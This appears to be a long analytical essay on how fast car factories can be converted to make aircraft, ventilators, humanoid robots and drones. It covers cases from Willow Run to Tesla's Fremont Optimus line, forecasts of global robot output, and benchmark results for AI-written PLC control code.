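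People disagreed much more about aircraft. In 1940, Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers union had proposed that carmakers use their spare capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. He defended the idea against GM's president, Charles Wilson, in a public debate on 31 March 1942. According to the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Reuther listed the machines at a Ford plant that made aircraft engines and claimed that carmakers could retool 85% of the machines. He said the other 15% would have to be new. These included the crankshaft lathes, because an aircraft engine's crankshaft needs more room to turn.

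Wilson replied that very few of GM's heavy presses could be used for wings and fuselages. He also complained that the plan didn't specify the plane's size, engine or armament, while the armed forces wanted 35 to 40 different types. Joseph Geschelin, a technical journalist who had toured the engine plants, doubted the 85% figure for another reason. He pointed out that two machines can both be called crankshaft lathes even though each fits only crankshafts of certain sizes.

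Ford's experience seems to contradict Reuther. When the company prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools met only about 10% of its needs. The figures may differ because Reuther was counting machines that could do the job after retooling, whereas Ford's figure probably covers equipment it could use as it was, including fixtures and cutting tools. The union and GM also had an interest in the answer, since the union wanted a say in running war production and GM was defending its decision to keep building cars through 1941. Neither figure covers the whole industry, so the share of car machinery that went into war work remains uncertain.

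Even carmakers with suitable machines might have needed more of them to make aircraft engines. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, compared an Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for the Cadillac's, and its crankshaft took 80, compared with 62. If every operation took equally long, a carmaker would have needed nearly four times as many machines to make Allison rods as fast as it had made Cadillac rods.

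Toolmakers were scarce too. Reuther had wanted carmakers to postpone their 1942 models by six months so that thousands of tool and die makers could work on aircraft tooling instead. He complained in the debate that some die shops stood idle while others had more work than they could handle, because each company planned only for itself. Better coordination between companies could therefore have reduced some of the delay.

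### How long the carmakers took

Across American industry, arms production grew only modestly in the first half of 1942 and then expanded rapidly by the end of the year, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for a defence think tank. This suggests that carmakers needed about six to ten months after building their last civilian cars to produce weapons in volume.

However, many of them had started well before February 1942. Packard and Ford agreed to make aircraft engines in 1940. Hudson was working on arms contracts long before it stopped making cars, according to a caption in the Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*. The government had also placed "educational orders", small contracts that let manufacturers learn to make a weapon and test their methods before a war. Wanek reports that the gunmaker Winchester expected its educational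 order to bring full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. Companies without such a head start would have taken longer.

Carmakers also did much of their war work in new buildings. Ford built a new plant for aircraft engines, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and Chevrolet agreed to build two. Chrysler's Dodge division built one in Chicago with 6.4 million square feet of floor space, as much as the whole American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. The government paid for 89% of the investment in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Car companies contributed managers, engineers and experience of mass production to these projects, but they often didn't provide the building or most of the machines.

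Manufacturers in the Second World War converted existing plants more often when the new product resembled the old one. According to Wanek, they made trucks and jeeps mostly in converted factories, whereas tanks and aircraft required both existing plants and new ones that the government paid for. Ford, for example, signed a contract in November 1941 to build jeeps to a design by its rival Willys-Overland, and was producing them by early 1942. Like a car, a jeep has an engine, a frame, axles and wheels, so Ford could use much of its ordinary equipment and many of its suppliers. Ford had also built several thousand jeeps of its own design earlier in 1941, so the few months between contract and production are a poor guide to how long a first attempt would take.

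Hudson's conversion falls between those for the jeep and the bomber. The company cleared out its car equipment and installed rows of machines to make aircraft parts, many of them car-making machines that its engineers had adapted. This account comes from a caption in the files of the car industry's wartime council, which had good reason to advertise such successes. The caption doesn't include the share of machines reused or how long the conversion took.

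Some reports of quick conversions describe changeovers using tooling that already existed. In July 1942 workers at GM's Fisher Body division took 19 minutes to switch a large drill from a diesel crankcase to a gun housing, according to the Detroit Public Library's *Workers operating radial drill at Fisher Body Division plant* (1942). They removed one fixture, put in another and changed the cutter. The caption calls this a major changeover "from one armament task to another", but somebody had already designed and made the second fixture. The drill could do both jobs because it was a general-purpose machine.

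Carmakers returned to making cars sooner than they had predicted. Near the end of the war in Europe, they warned that the first new cars might not appear until nine months after Germany's defeat, Time reported. They had a reason to be pessimistic, since they were asking for priority in buying machine tools and for permission to move government-owned equipment out of their plants. A government official had predicted three months. Ford built its first post-war car in July 1945, less than two months after the German surrender. But the early post-war cars were mostly slightly altered 1942 models, for which the companies still had dies and drawings.

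### Willow Run

Ford excelled at mass production, but it took a long time to switch to bombers when it had neither a suitable building nor experience with the product. The bomber was the four-engined B-24, an existing design by Consolidated Aircraft. In 1941 the government planned for Ford's Willow Run plant to make 200 complete bombers a month, plus 150 kits of parts for assembly elsewhere.

A *Chronology* of the plant gives the main dates:

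| Date | Event | Months since groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| 10 September 1942 | first B-24 | 17 |
| June 1943 | employment peaks at 42,506 | 26 |
| August 1943 | Army Air Forces confront Ford over missed schedules | 28 |
| March 1944 | production peaks at one bomber every 63 minutes | 35 |

The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts the peak in April 1944 instead, when workers produced 453 bombers in 468 working hours. On either date, Ford had taken about three years to reach the one bomber an hour that its production chief, Charles Sorensen, had promised. It may have passed the government's original target of 350 a month somewhat earlier.

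More than half of the three years passed after Ford completed its first bomber. By then it had a building and machines, but it still had to make the bombers quickly and in large numbers. A B-24 contained more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. The government also kept changing the design as it learned from combat, and each change required slow, expensive alterations to an assembly line that Ford had planned for a fixed design.

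Consolidated's original drawings for the B-24 covered only about 80% of the aircraft and often contradicted each other, because the company had relied on skilled workers to fill in what was missing. Ford replaced about 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Although the B-24 was already flying, Ford had to turn what Consolidated's workers knew into written instructions before it could mass-produce the plane.

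Ford also had trouble finding workers. The plant stood outside Detroit, and housing nearby was so scarce that some employees camped close to the plant until the police evicted them in August 1942. Ford taught recruits riveting and other skills in classrooms at the plant. By June 1944, shortly after output peaked, employment had fallen by a third from its peak. Practice and better methods probably explain part of the drop, but Ford had also agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work to other manufacturers.

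Other new aircraft plants were slow too. None of the combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and none reached full production before 1943, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A year after the attack, the new bomber plants in Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less. The country was starting to have more factory space and machine tools than it could use. The history attributes the late deliveries to poor management and shortages of materials and labour, among other difficulties.

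Willow Run eventually built 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits. Ford brought mainly managers, engineers and production methods to the plant from its car business. Some of those methods transferred well. For example, Ford shaped the aluminium with hard steel dies, which proved more precise and lasted longer than the softer metal dies that aircraft makers thought were safer for the parts.

### General Motors' ventilators

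In March 2020 hospitals expected to run short of ventilators. GM teamed up with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. Ventec's workers normally assembled about a dozen a week on benches with hand tools, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*.

GM and Ventec first spoke on 17 and 18 March. They chose to make the V+Pro, a simpler version of Ventec's main product, at a partly idle GM car-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Fortune (2020) reported that the companies were spending millions of dollars before they could be sure they would recover the money. A White House adviser accused GM of wasting days before committing to the investment, but GM's head of manufacturing said he doubted that anybody could have gone faster.

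General Motors (2020) announced the start of mass production of ventilators on 14 April, four weeks after the first call. Hospitals near Chicago received the first ones within days. That is very fast for a medical device. Getting to full output took longer. The companies had planned to make 10,000 a month from mid-April, but they expected to ship only about 600 by the end of April, according to Just Auto.

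General Motors (2020) reported delivering the 30,000th and last ventilator of the government's order on 31 August. If about 600 shipped in April, deliveries averaged roughly 7,350 a month from May to August. GM counts 154 days for the order, which puts the start at the end of March. Counting from the first call adds about two weeks.

Robots had little to do with the speed. ASME reports that workers assembled the ventilators by hand at hundreds of new workstations, not on a GM production line. More than 1,000 people from the Kokomo area were to build them, according to EV Design & Manufacturing. If 1,000 people each worked 160 hours in a month and built 7,350 ventilators, each ventilator would have taken about 22 hours of labour. This rough estimate excludes labour at suppliers, but it is consistent with a job that depended much more on people than on machines.

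Hand assembly let GM start quickly. GM could add a workstation with a bench, tools, parts and a trained worker, and it didn't have to design grippers or program robots for a product it would make for only a few months. Final assembly needed very little of the tooling that takes so long on a car line. But GM had to recruit and train a large workforce, and did much of this while production was starting.

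GM also reused its suppliers and purchasing staff. Ventec's usual ventilators had about 700 components each, and its supply chain was fairly limited because it built so few. GM knew which companies could make similar parts in bulk. Twin City Die Castings, a Minneapolis company that supplied GM with car parts, made ventilator components, including a small piston for the compressor. Automation probably mattered more at suppliers like this one, which could make new shapes on their existing machines once they had the moulds.

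Ventec supplied the ventilator's design and the detailed knowledge of how to build it. Its engineers worked alongside GM's in Kokomo, and one of them recalled days that began at 6 a.m. and ended at 3 a.m. Ventec had only one large partner to train, whereas training other companies had held up some arms makers in 1942. Reed said that companies with experience of a weapon were so swamped with requests to train others that they asked whether they should be training or producing (War Production Board).

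After the last delivery, GM handed control of the operation to Ventec, which kept making ventilators there. Nobody had to turn the workstations back into a car-electronics line immediately, so the project provides no evidence of how long that would have taken.

### Ford's ventilators and the British challenge

Ford also chose an existing design. It worked with GE Healthcare to make a simple ventilator designed by Airon, a small Florida company that had been making about three a day. The ventilator runs on compressed gas and needs no electricity. Ford set up production at a components plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and planned to employ about 500 of its workers there.

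The government agreed to pay $336 million for 50,000 of the Airon ventilators, to be delivered by 13 July. That was $6,720 each, compared with $16,300 for each of GM's, partly because the Airon machine was much simpler. Ford began production in the second half of April and finished the order around the end of August, some weeks late. It took about as long as GM but made many more ventilators, though their simplicity made them less useful for the sickest patients.

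In both projects, companies with large factories copied a product that a small company had already tested and sold. Britain's Ventilator Challenge, which the government launched in mid-March 2020, also included new designs. The appliance maker Dyson designed a ventilator called the CoVent within weeks and received an order for 10,000, conditional on regulatory approval. In late April the government told Dyson that it no longer needed the machine, and none went to British hospitals.

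A consortium that included Airbus, Ford and McLaren did much better with designs from two established medical equipment manufacturers. One was an existing portable ventilator from Smiths, and the other was adapted from Penlon's anaesthesia machines. The consortium made more than 13,000 ventilators by early July, less than four months after the government's request.

Existing designs did better in this comparison, but Dyson's project isn't a reliable measure of how long a new one takes. Fewer patients needed ventilators than the government had feared, and doctors learned more about what those patients required while the designers worked. Dyson might have reached volume production if the demand had lasted. It still had to get approval for a machine that no hospital had used, whereas the consortium could start from components and designs with a record of safe use.

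### Why national output is a poor measure of conversion time

Wartime production figures can make conversion look faster or slower than it was. Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product, and used them to estimate how quickly robot production might grow after a similar shock. For each case, they compared yearly growth in output before and after demand rose. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column below divides the multiplier after the rise by the multiplier before it.

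| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
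| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks multiply the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes rubber and drones. They acknowledge that these cases may be too optimistic for robots, because a wartime government can order whole industries to change what they make. They also acknowledge that demand for capable robots could be far larger than in any of the six cases.

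These multipliers depend heavily on how much a country was already making. Suppose two countries each take a year to convert a car plant that can then build 5,000 tanks a year. If one country was already making 100 tanks a year and the other 10,000, the converted plant multiplies output by 51 in the first country and by 1.5 in the second, even though both conversions took the same time.

Growth in national output also combines gains from converted plants, new plants, longer shifts and workers' increasing skill. American aircraft production was growing before Pearl Harbor, even though none of the new combat-plane factories had delivered anything. The growth came from established aircraft makers, which had enlarged their plants with the help of British and French orders. Someone looking only at the 1941 national total could have concluded that the new factories were already producing.

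A large increase in production can also take years. Synthetic rubber has the highest multiplier in the table, but the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, according to Denain and Rivière. Small drones have the lowest multiplier, although Ukrainian workshops began making them without any traditional factories and production rose to more than 2 million a year.

Figures for a single company have the same problem. General Motors reported that Ventec's monthly ventilator production increased 80-fold during the pandemic. The increase was that large mainly because Ventec had been making very few ventilators. It would have been much smaller if GM had worked with a large ventilator manufacturer, even if the work in Kokomo had taken just as long.

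## How long does it take to turn a car plant into a robot or drone plant?

Tesla took at most five and a half months to go from building cars to building humanoid robots on a new line in the same part of its factory in Fremont, California. It expects to need at least another year to reach the line's planned production rate. Carmakers have rarely switched to such a different product in peacetime, so Fremont is probably the best evidence. Much of that evidence comes from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, whose predicted dates for the robot have often been wrong.

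### Tesla's Fremont plant

Tesla announced its Optimus robot in 2021. In January 2026 it said it would stop making the Model S and Model X, its two oldest cars, and use their part of the Fremont factory to build Optimus. The Model 3 and Model Y, which account for most of the factory's work, would still be made there, according to the City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026).

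Tesla lost few sales by making the switch. The old line could build 100,000 cars a year, but Tesla was selling only about 30,000, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). A company whose line built a popular car would have more reason to delay.

| Date | Event | Time since the last cars |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | city confirms the plan | about 3 months before |
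| early May 2026 | last Model S and Model X | 0 |
| about late June 2026 | old line gone, after 46 days of work | 1½ months |
| July 2026 | Tesla is installing the first robot lines | 2–3 months |
| August 2026 | several hundred robots a week | 3–4 months |
| 21 October 2026 | Tesla reports production on its high-volume lines | 5½ months |
| end of 2026 (target) | more than 1,000 robots a week | 8 months |
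| around the end of 2027 (forecast) | first robots for outside customers | about 20 months |
| October 2027 or later (forecast) | about 20,000 robots a week | at least 17 months |

Removing the old line was one of the quicker steps, as it was at Ford's Louisville plant. The 46-day figure comes from a Tesla video, which Dnistran describes in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. The date in the table assumes that the work began right after Tesla built the last cars. Tesla may have started earlier on the equipment for small parts, which it planned to remove before the final assembly line.

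In April, Musk had set a goal of four months from the last car to the first robot on the new line, and said he didn't think any other company had done this. Counting from early May, the target was early September. In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Optimus line as under construction, with production expected "soon". The next quarterly update, on 21 October, reported that production had started. Tesla could have met the goal or missed it by several weeks.

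Even five and a half months is fast. Ford's Louisville plant has been out of production for twice as long, and Denain and Rivière allow 6–10 months for an ordinary retool. But Tesla's target is easier to meet. Ford has to build a truck that is safe on public roads and that customers will buy, while Tesla could meet its target with a robot that never left its own buildings. Building robots also doesn't require a paint shop for two-tonne bodies or a pit for aligning wheels.

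### What Tesla kept

Tesla seems to have kept almost none of the old production equipment. Musk said in April that the company would dismantle the entire line and install new machines, wiring, communications and testing equipment. Neither he nor Tesla's quarterly updates mention any machine from the car line that now makes robots. Tesla may have moved some of the old robot arms to its other lines, but it hasn't reported doing so.

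A framing station built around the sides of a Model S can't be used for Optimus, and conveyors for cars weighing more than two tonnes are far too large and widely spaced for a 70-kilogram robot. The project was a conversion, although the city called it "retooling", because Optimus is so different from the products a car line is designed to build.

Tesla kept the building, with its power supply and transport links, and the people. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X to the robot, and dozens more from the Model Y. They already knew how to install and commission a line at this site, which probably saved Tesla a lot of time. The city expected no job losses and thought the number of employees might grow.

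Keeping the Fremont building gives Tesla a smaller advantage than the quick start there suggests. Tesla is also building a new Optimus factory in Texas, where Musk expects production to begin around summer 2027. That is about nine months after Fremont's high-volume line started, but possibly before Fremont reaches its full production rate. The two projects aren't fully comparable, because the Texas factory will make a later version of the robot.

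### Pilot robots and production robots

Tesla was making robots at Fremont before the new line was ready, using a pilot line, which manufacturers use to build small numbers of a product while still correcting its design. Alvarez (2026) reported on the pilot line in *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory* on 21 May, when the 46 days of dismantling were probably less than half over.

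The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Optimus output had risen roughly tenfold in recent months. According to Lambert's summary of that report, Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in small-batch testing between April and June, and several hundred a week in August. The new line was still under construction in July, so some or all of the August robots may have come from the pilot equipment. The increase therefore doesn't show that a car line can be converted in three months to build several hundred robots a week.

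The October announcement is better evidence about the new line, but it includes little about the line's output. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla called the line's status an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Musk said the company had installed the "vast majority" of a line able to make a million robots a year. Musk thought it would take a year, maybe longer, to reach that rate.

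A factory can therefore have most of its equipment in place and still be far from full production. Even if managers reach their target of 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, the line will be running at about 5% of its planned rate.

Tesla can't yet sell the robots, either. Most stay inside the company for testing, training and collecting data, and those working in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Lambert adds that Tesla does not plan to commercialise the current, third version, because the commercial one has to meet stricter durability standards. Fremont's ramp-up has therefore not begun, if ramp-up is counted from the first saleable product.

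### Parts, hands and slipping dates

A big reason for the slow start is the lack of existing parts suppliers. When Tesla began making cars, it could buy windscreens, mirrors and wheels from companies that had made them for decades. For Optimus, "there is no supply chain", Musk said on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call. Tesla has had to find firms willing to develop each part or make it in-house. Musk expected Optimus to be the hardest Tesla product yet to scale up, because everything on it is new.

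On the same call, a Tesla manager said the robot needs metal injection moulding (which forms small, intricate parts from metal powder) and flexible printed circuits (which can bend around a joint) more than cars do. Few suppliers of car bodies or seats would have the equipment for either. Tesla designs the robot's power electronics and circuit boards itself, but other companies make them. A converted car plant can therefore be held up waiting for parts from dozens of other factories where workers are also learning to make something new.

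Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk told investors in April that production would move only as fast as the slowest of them. This is true of cars too, as the chip shortage of 2021 showed, but most parts of a new car resemble parts that somebody already makes in large numbers.

Hands have been especially difficult. The September reports described hands that break easily, parts that don't line up on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at higher volumes. In October, an Optimus engineer said that the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware and that some custom gears were still not reliable enough (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin, they don't heal.

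Durability also affects how many hands a factory has to make. A million new robots a year need two million hands. If a hand lasted only six months in constant use, a fleet of a million robots would need another four million hands a year as replacements. Tesla would then need three times the hand-making capacity required for new robots alone.

Tesla was still changing the robot's design in October, when most of the line was already installed. Ford had the same difficulty with the B-24 at Willow Run. Tesla has chosen to install early and accept some rework. This gives it robots to learn from sooner, but a large change to the hand could make some of the new equipment obsolete before that equipment has produced much.

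Software adds a separate delay. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Building that many would take six months to a year at 400 robots a week, or 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week. A company making a product with simpler software, such as a pump, would not need this step.

Musk's forecasts for Tesla's robots have been poor. According to Fortune (2026), he said low production would begin by 2025 and high production would "hopefully" follow in 2026, allowing other companies to use the robots. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 robots that year. A year later, he admitted that none were doing useful work in its factories.

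Musk now expects to deliver Optimus robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. Hale (2026) reported in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* on 6 December 2026 that Musk had repeated this date without saying how many robots he meant, and that Tesla's report still gave no capacity for the line. If he is right this time, Tesla will have taken about 20 months to go from its last car to its first robot for a customer, after about five years of development.

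### Drones and air defence in Europe

Renault's drone project, Chorus, has moved more slowly. The first contact came in late 2024, and the French press reported the plan in January 2026. Renault's partner is Turgis Gaillard, a small French defence company that already had a design for the drone. Renault's task was to make it cheaper and faster to build, much as GM had done with Ventec's ventilator.

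The project's dates have slipped even though it uses an existing design. Renault also chose a new dedicated line over adapting one that makes car parts. The target reported in January was up to 600 drones a month, with the airframes built at Le Mans and the engines at Cléon.

That target, about 28 drones per working day, helps explain the choice. A busy car line turns out that many cars in half an hour. At such a low rate, a manufacturer can do much of the assembly by hand and has little use for a body shop full of welding robots. Renault contributes its purchasing, production engineers and some floor space, and the car plants around the new line can carry on as before. Chorus is therefore weak evidence about how quickly car equipment can switch to drones, because the project requires little of that equipment to be converted.

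Manufacturers can also change the product to suit the machines they have. Toutatis, a small attack drone from the French defence company Thales, was redesigned for moulding. Such a redesign usually changes the shape of the parts as well as the material. A moulded part needs walls of similar thickness to cool evenly and slightly sloping sides to come out of the mould. Designers can often combine several parts into one, which saves assembly work. A car supplier with suitable moulding machines can then make the parts in large numbers, though it still has to wait for the moulds.

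Volkswagen is looking for new work for its factory in Osnabrück, Germany, where production of the plant's last model, the T-Roc Cabriolet, is due to end in 2027. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was in talks with the Israeli defence company Rafael about making equipment for the Iron Dome air-defence system there, such as trucks, launchers and generators, but not missiles. The newspaper said production could start in 12 to 18 months, though this was a forecast made during negotiations. Much of this is vehicle work or heavy metalwork, so it suits a car plant's staff better than building drones or humanoid robots would.

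### Could the world's car plants make a billion robots a year?

Forecasters have used car plants to estimate how many robots the world could make. In 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories might produce about a billion robots a year. He assumed that robots had become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs, so demand would be enormous.

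His estimate rests on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of product. He assumed that a robot weighs 80 kilograms and that factories could turn car capacity into robot capacity with 50% efficiency:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests the world might reach that number in under five years. He cites the car companies that switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War "in a matter of years", although they built many of the planes in new factories with new machines.

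He acknowledges that the estimate is rough and asks readers who know manufacturing whether the conversion is feasible. He also notes that an input such as a particular sensor might become the bottleneck. If factories can't convert, he expects growth to take much longer. If output doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. In a later discussion, he accepted that robots might need twice as much processing per kilogram as cars and said he should have included this. That would halve the estimate to about 420 million.

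Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, replied with two guesses. If humans ran the effort and treated robots as the key to winning a war, he thought annual robot output might grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI directed the whole effort and governments waived the usual rules, he guessed that annual output would reach a billion within about a year.

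Kokotajlo's five-year figure is more optimistic than the history he based it on suggests. By his own reading, American production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. If robot output grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled annually, it would take about 12 years to reach a billion. Using the yearly multiplier of 2.8 that Denain and Rivière calculated for American fighters gives about 11 years. Todd similarly responded that even wartime production had not grown tenfold for five years running.

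The guess about superintelligence can't be checked against past cases in the same way. Todd thought a fivefold speed-up over the human-only case sounded plausible, and his essay gives a range of 2 to 10 times. These are guesses about how much faster the work could go with better planning and round-the-clock robot labour. They also depend on what the car plants can contribute at the start.

Readers disagreed about how long conversion would take. One argument for conversion was that cars and humanoid robots use the same basic components, such as batteries, chips, motors and sensors, with similar tolerances. Robots also don't need some of a car plant's most expensive machines, such as the giant presses that cast large sections of a car body. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on networks of nearby suppliers, and robots need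 far more precise moving parts than cars do. The commenter thought the move from laboratory to factory would take 20 years.

Fremont gives some support to both views. Twenty years looks far too pessimistic for a first factory, since Tesla was making hundreds of robots a week about five years after announcing Optimus. But the commenter was right about suppliers, because Tesla had to build a new supply chain even though the components were similar on paper.

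### Weight as a measure of capacity

Todd's formula gives about 940,000 robots a year for a line that could make 100,000 cars a year, which is close to the million a year Tesla is aiming for at Fremont.

This agreement is mostly a coincidence. The formula treats car-making capacity as something a factory can redirect, losing half of it in the process. Tesla removed the old line and bought new equipment, so the old line's output had no direct effect on the new line's. With enough money and floor space, Tesla could have installed machines for half a million robots or for two million.

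Other measures of the same conversion give very different results. The table below uses a weight of about 2.2 tonnes per car, typical of a Model S or Model X, and about 30,000 parts per car, a common estimate that counts every screw.

| Measure | Old car line at capacity | Robot line at planned rate |
|---|---|---|
| Units per year | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Total weight per year | about 220,000 tonnes | about 70,000 tonnes |
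| Average time between units, running nonstop | 5 min 15 s | 32 s |
| Parts per year | about 3 billion | at least 10 billion |

The robot line would do about a third as much work as the car line measured by weight, but more than three times as much measured by number of parts. Weight is likely to overstate how many robots a given amount of car-making capacity could produce, because each part takes time to make, inspect and fit, and a small gear for a finger can take as much machine time as a much heavier bracket.

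Output also depends on the time each unit takes, so a car line that releases one vehicle a minute can't release ten robots a minute just because they are lighter. If each car line became a robot line of the same speed, 90 million cars a year would become 90 million robots, about a tenth of Todd's figure. This estimate is probably too low, because robots are small enough for a plant to fit several parallel lines in the space of one car line. But the extra lines would require new equipment and either more workers or more automation.

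Electric motors are an example of the problem further up the supply chain. A modern car has dozens of small ones, for things like windows, seats and pumps, and a humanoid robot has dozens in its joints and hands. If a robot needs about as many as a car, 840 million robots would need more than nine times as many small motors as 90 million cars. Many of the robots' motors would also need precise gears that a window motor does not. The presses and welding robots that make steel car bodies, which account for much of a car's weight, would be mostly idle.

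Fremont's output is still very small. If "several hundred" means 500 robots a week, the plant produced 35 tonnes of robots a week in August, less than 1% of the weight the old line could have produced. Todd assumed 50%, but he allowed five years for the conversion, and Tesla had been working on the new line for a few months, so it would be unfair to reject his estimate yet. If Tesla reaches a million robots a year, the ratio will rise to about 32%, not far below his assumption.

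But even that would not show that the world's car plants could follow within five years. Tesla converted one underused line with help from engineers on its other lines, and suppliers could concentrate on a single customer. If carmakers converted hundreds of plants at once, they would compete for the same toolmakers, automation engineers and makers of precision gears, and would need those suppliers to grow far beyond what the car industry has required of them. A better estimate would start from how quickly the factories that make the scarcest parts, such as hands and gears, could expand.

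## How much of the engineering work can AI do?

AI can do much of the design and programming for a new product, but little of the work on the factory floor. In tests published in 2026, the best system wrote machining programs that left about 97% of a part's surface within a tenth of a millimetre of the design. A leading language model wrote control programs that succeeded in 84% of simple cases and about a quarter of hard ones. Nearly all of these tests took place in simulation. Even with perfect programs, people have to make the tools, install the equipment and find out why the first parts are wrong.

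### Who does the work

| People | Main job | Part they can do at a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Product designers | set the product's shape, materials and tolerances | nearly all, apart from testing prototypes |
| Process planners | choose the operations, their order and the machines | nearly all |
| Toolmakers | make dies, moulds, grippers and fixtures | drawings and machining programs |
| Robot and PLC programmers | write the robots' motions and the line's sequence | a first version |
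| Installers | move, assemble and align equipment | the layout |
| Electricians | connect motors, sensors and controllers | wiring diagrams |
| Commissioning engineers | run the line and correct it | tests in simulation, some fault-finding |
| Quality engineers | measure parts and approve the process | inspection plans and analysis |

Companies rarely publish how the hours divide among these people. The best figures are for commissioning, and they are old. Wünsch (2008), in *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme*, cites 1997 data from the German machine tool builders' association. Commissioning took 15–25% of the total time of a plant project. Up to 90% of commissioning time went on electrical equipment and controls, and up to 70% of that went on software faults, so software faults took up to 63% of commissioning time. Production equipment contains more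 software now, but programmers also have better ways of testing it, so the share could have risen or fallen.

Wünsch also cites a 1996 estimate that more than 85% of the faults and damage during commissioning came from mistakes made in development. If AI improves the desk work, it could therefore shorten some of the floor work too.

### PLC programs

Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly on PLC code than on most of the other engineering tasks. A PLC repeats a short cycle in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A program can do the wrong thing even if it compiles, which means that software can translate it into a form the controller can run.

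In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues tested eight language models on 301 small programs and compared every output with that of a correct program after every cycle. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, the success rate was 87% for programs of up to 20 lines and 49% for those over 80 lines. One faulty program was supposed to shift four stored values by one place, as programmers do to track parts on a conveyor, but it copied the newest value into all four. A later reset hid the mistake, so checking only the final outputs would have missed it.

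*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to simulated machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of cases that involved either a single function or several functions within one job, but in only 24.5% of cases where independent jobs had to share equipment. A car body line needs this kind of coordination constantly, for example to keep two robots out of the same space. In the hard tasks that involved moving machines into position, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 65% of runs.

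In one failure that Kim and colleagues describe, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the part. In another, the program holds on to a part until the next machine confirms receipt, which can't happen until the gripper lets go. This second program passed its checks because the AI had also written them, based on the same misunderstanding.

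These scores are probably below what AI can achieve now. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and it had one attempt at each program, with no tools or feedback. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a system for compiling, running and repairing their code. The 65 tasks required new code to fit into an existing project, and scores measured how closely the outputs matched those of a correct program. One of the weaker models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 23 to 54 out of 100 when it could check its work. GPT-5.5 scored 65, only slightly above the 64 it reached with the best rival method, so better checking may help weaker models most.

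Tu and colleagues, who work for the appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary, KUKA, report that internal projects needed 45% less time for PLC development with AI. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't cover the rest of the launch.

Much larger savings are possible for some kinds of control. *Spec2Control* (2025) describes a system that turns written requirements into control diagrams with more than 97% correctness and around 95% less effort than manual engineering. But the system did not yet handle sequential logic, in which one step has to finish before another starts, and assembly lines depend heavily on this kind of logic.

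Tests on real equipment are still rare and small. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) used AI to program the real PLC of a demonstration plant that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave the model the plant's list of signals, its labels and some existing code, but also had to explain where the discs were stored, which way the conveyor ran and in what order the pushers stood. An engineer started each compilation and confirmed the transfer to the controller. The code ran successfully, but they have not yet measured how often the system produces correct code.

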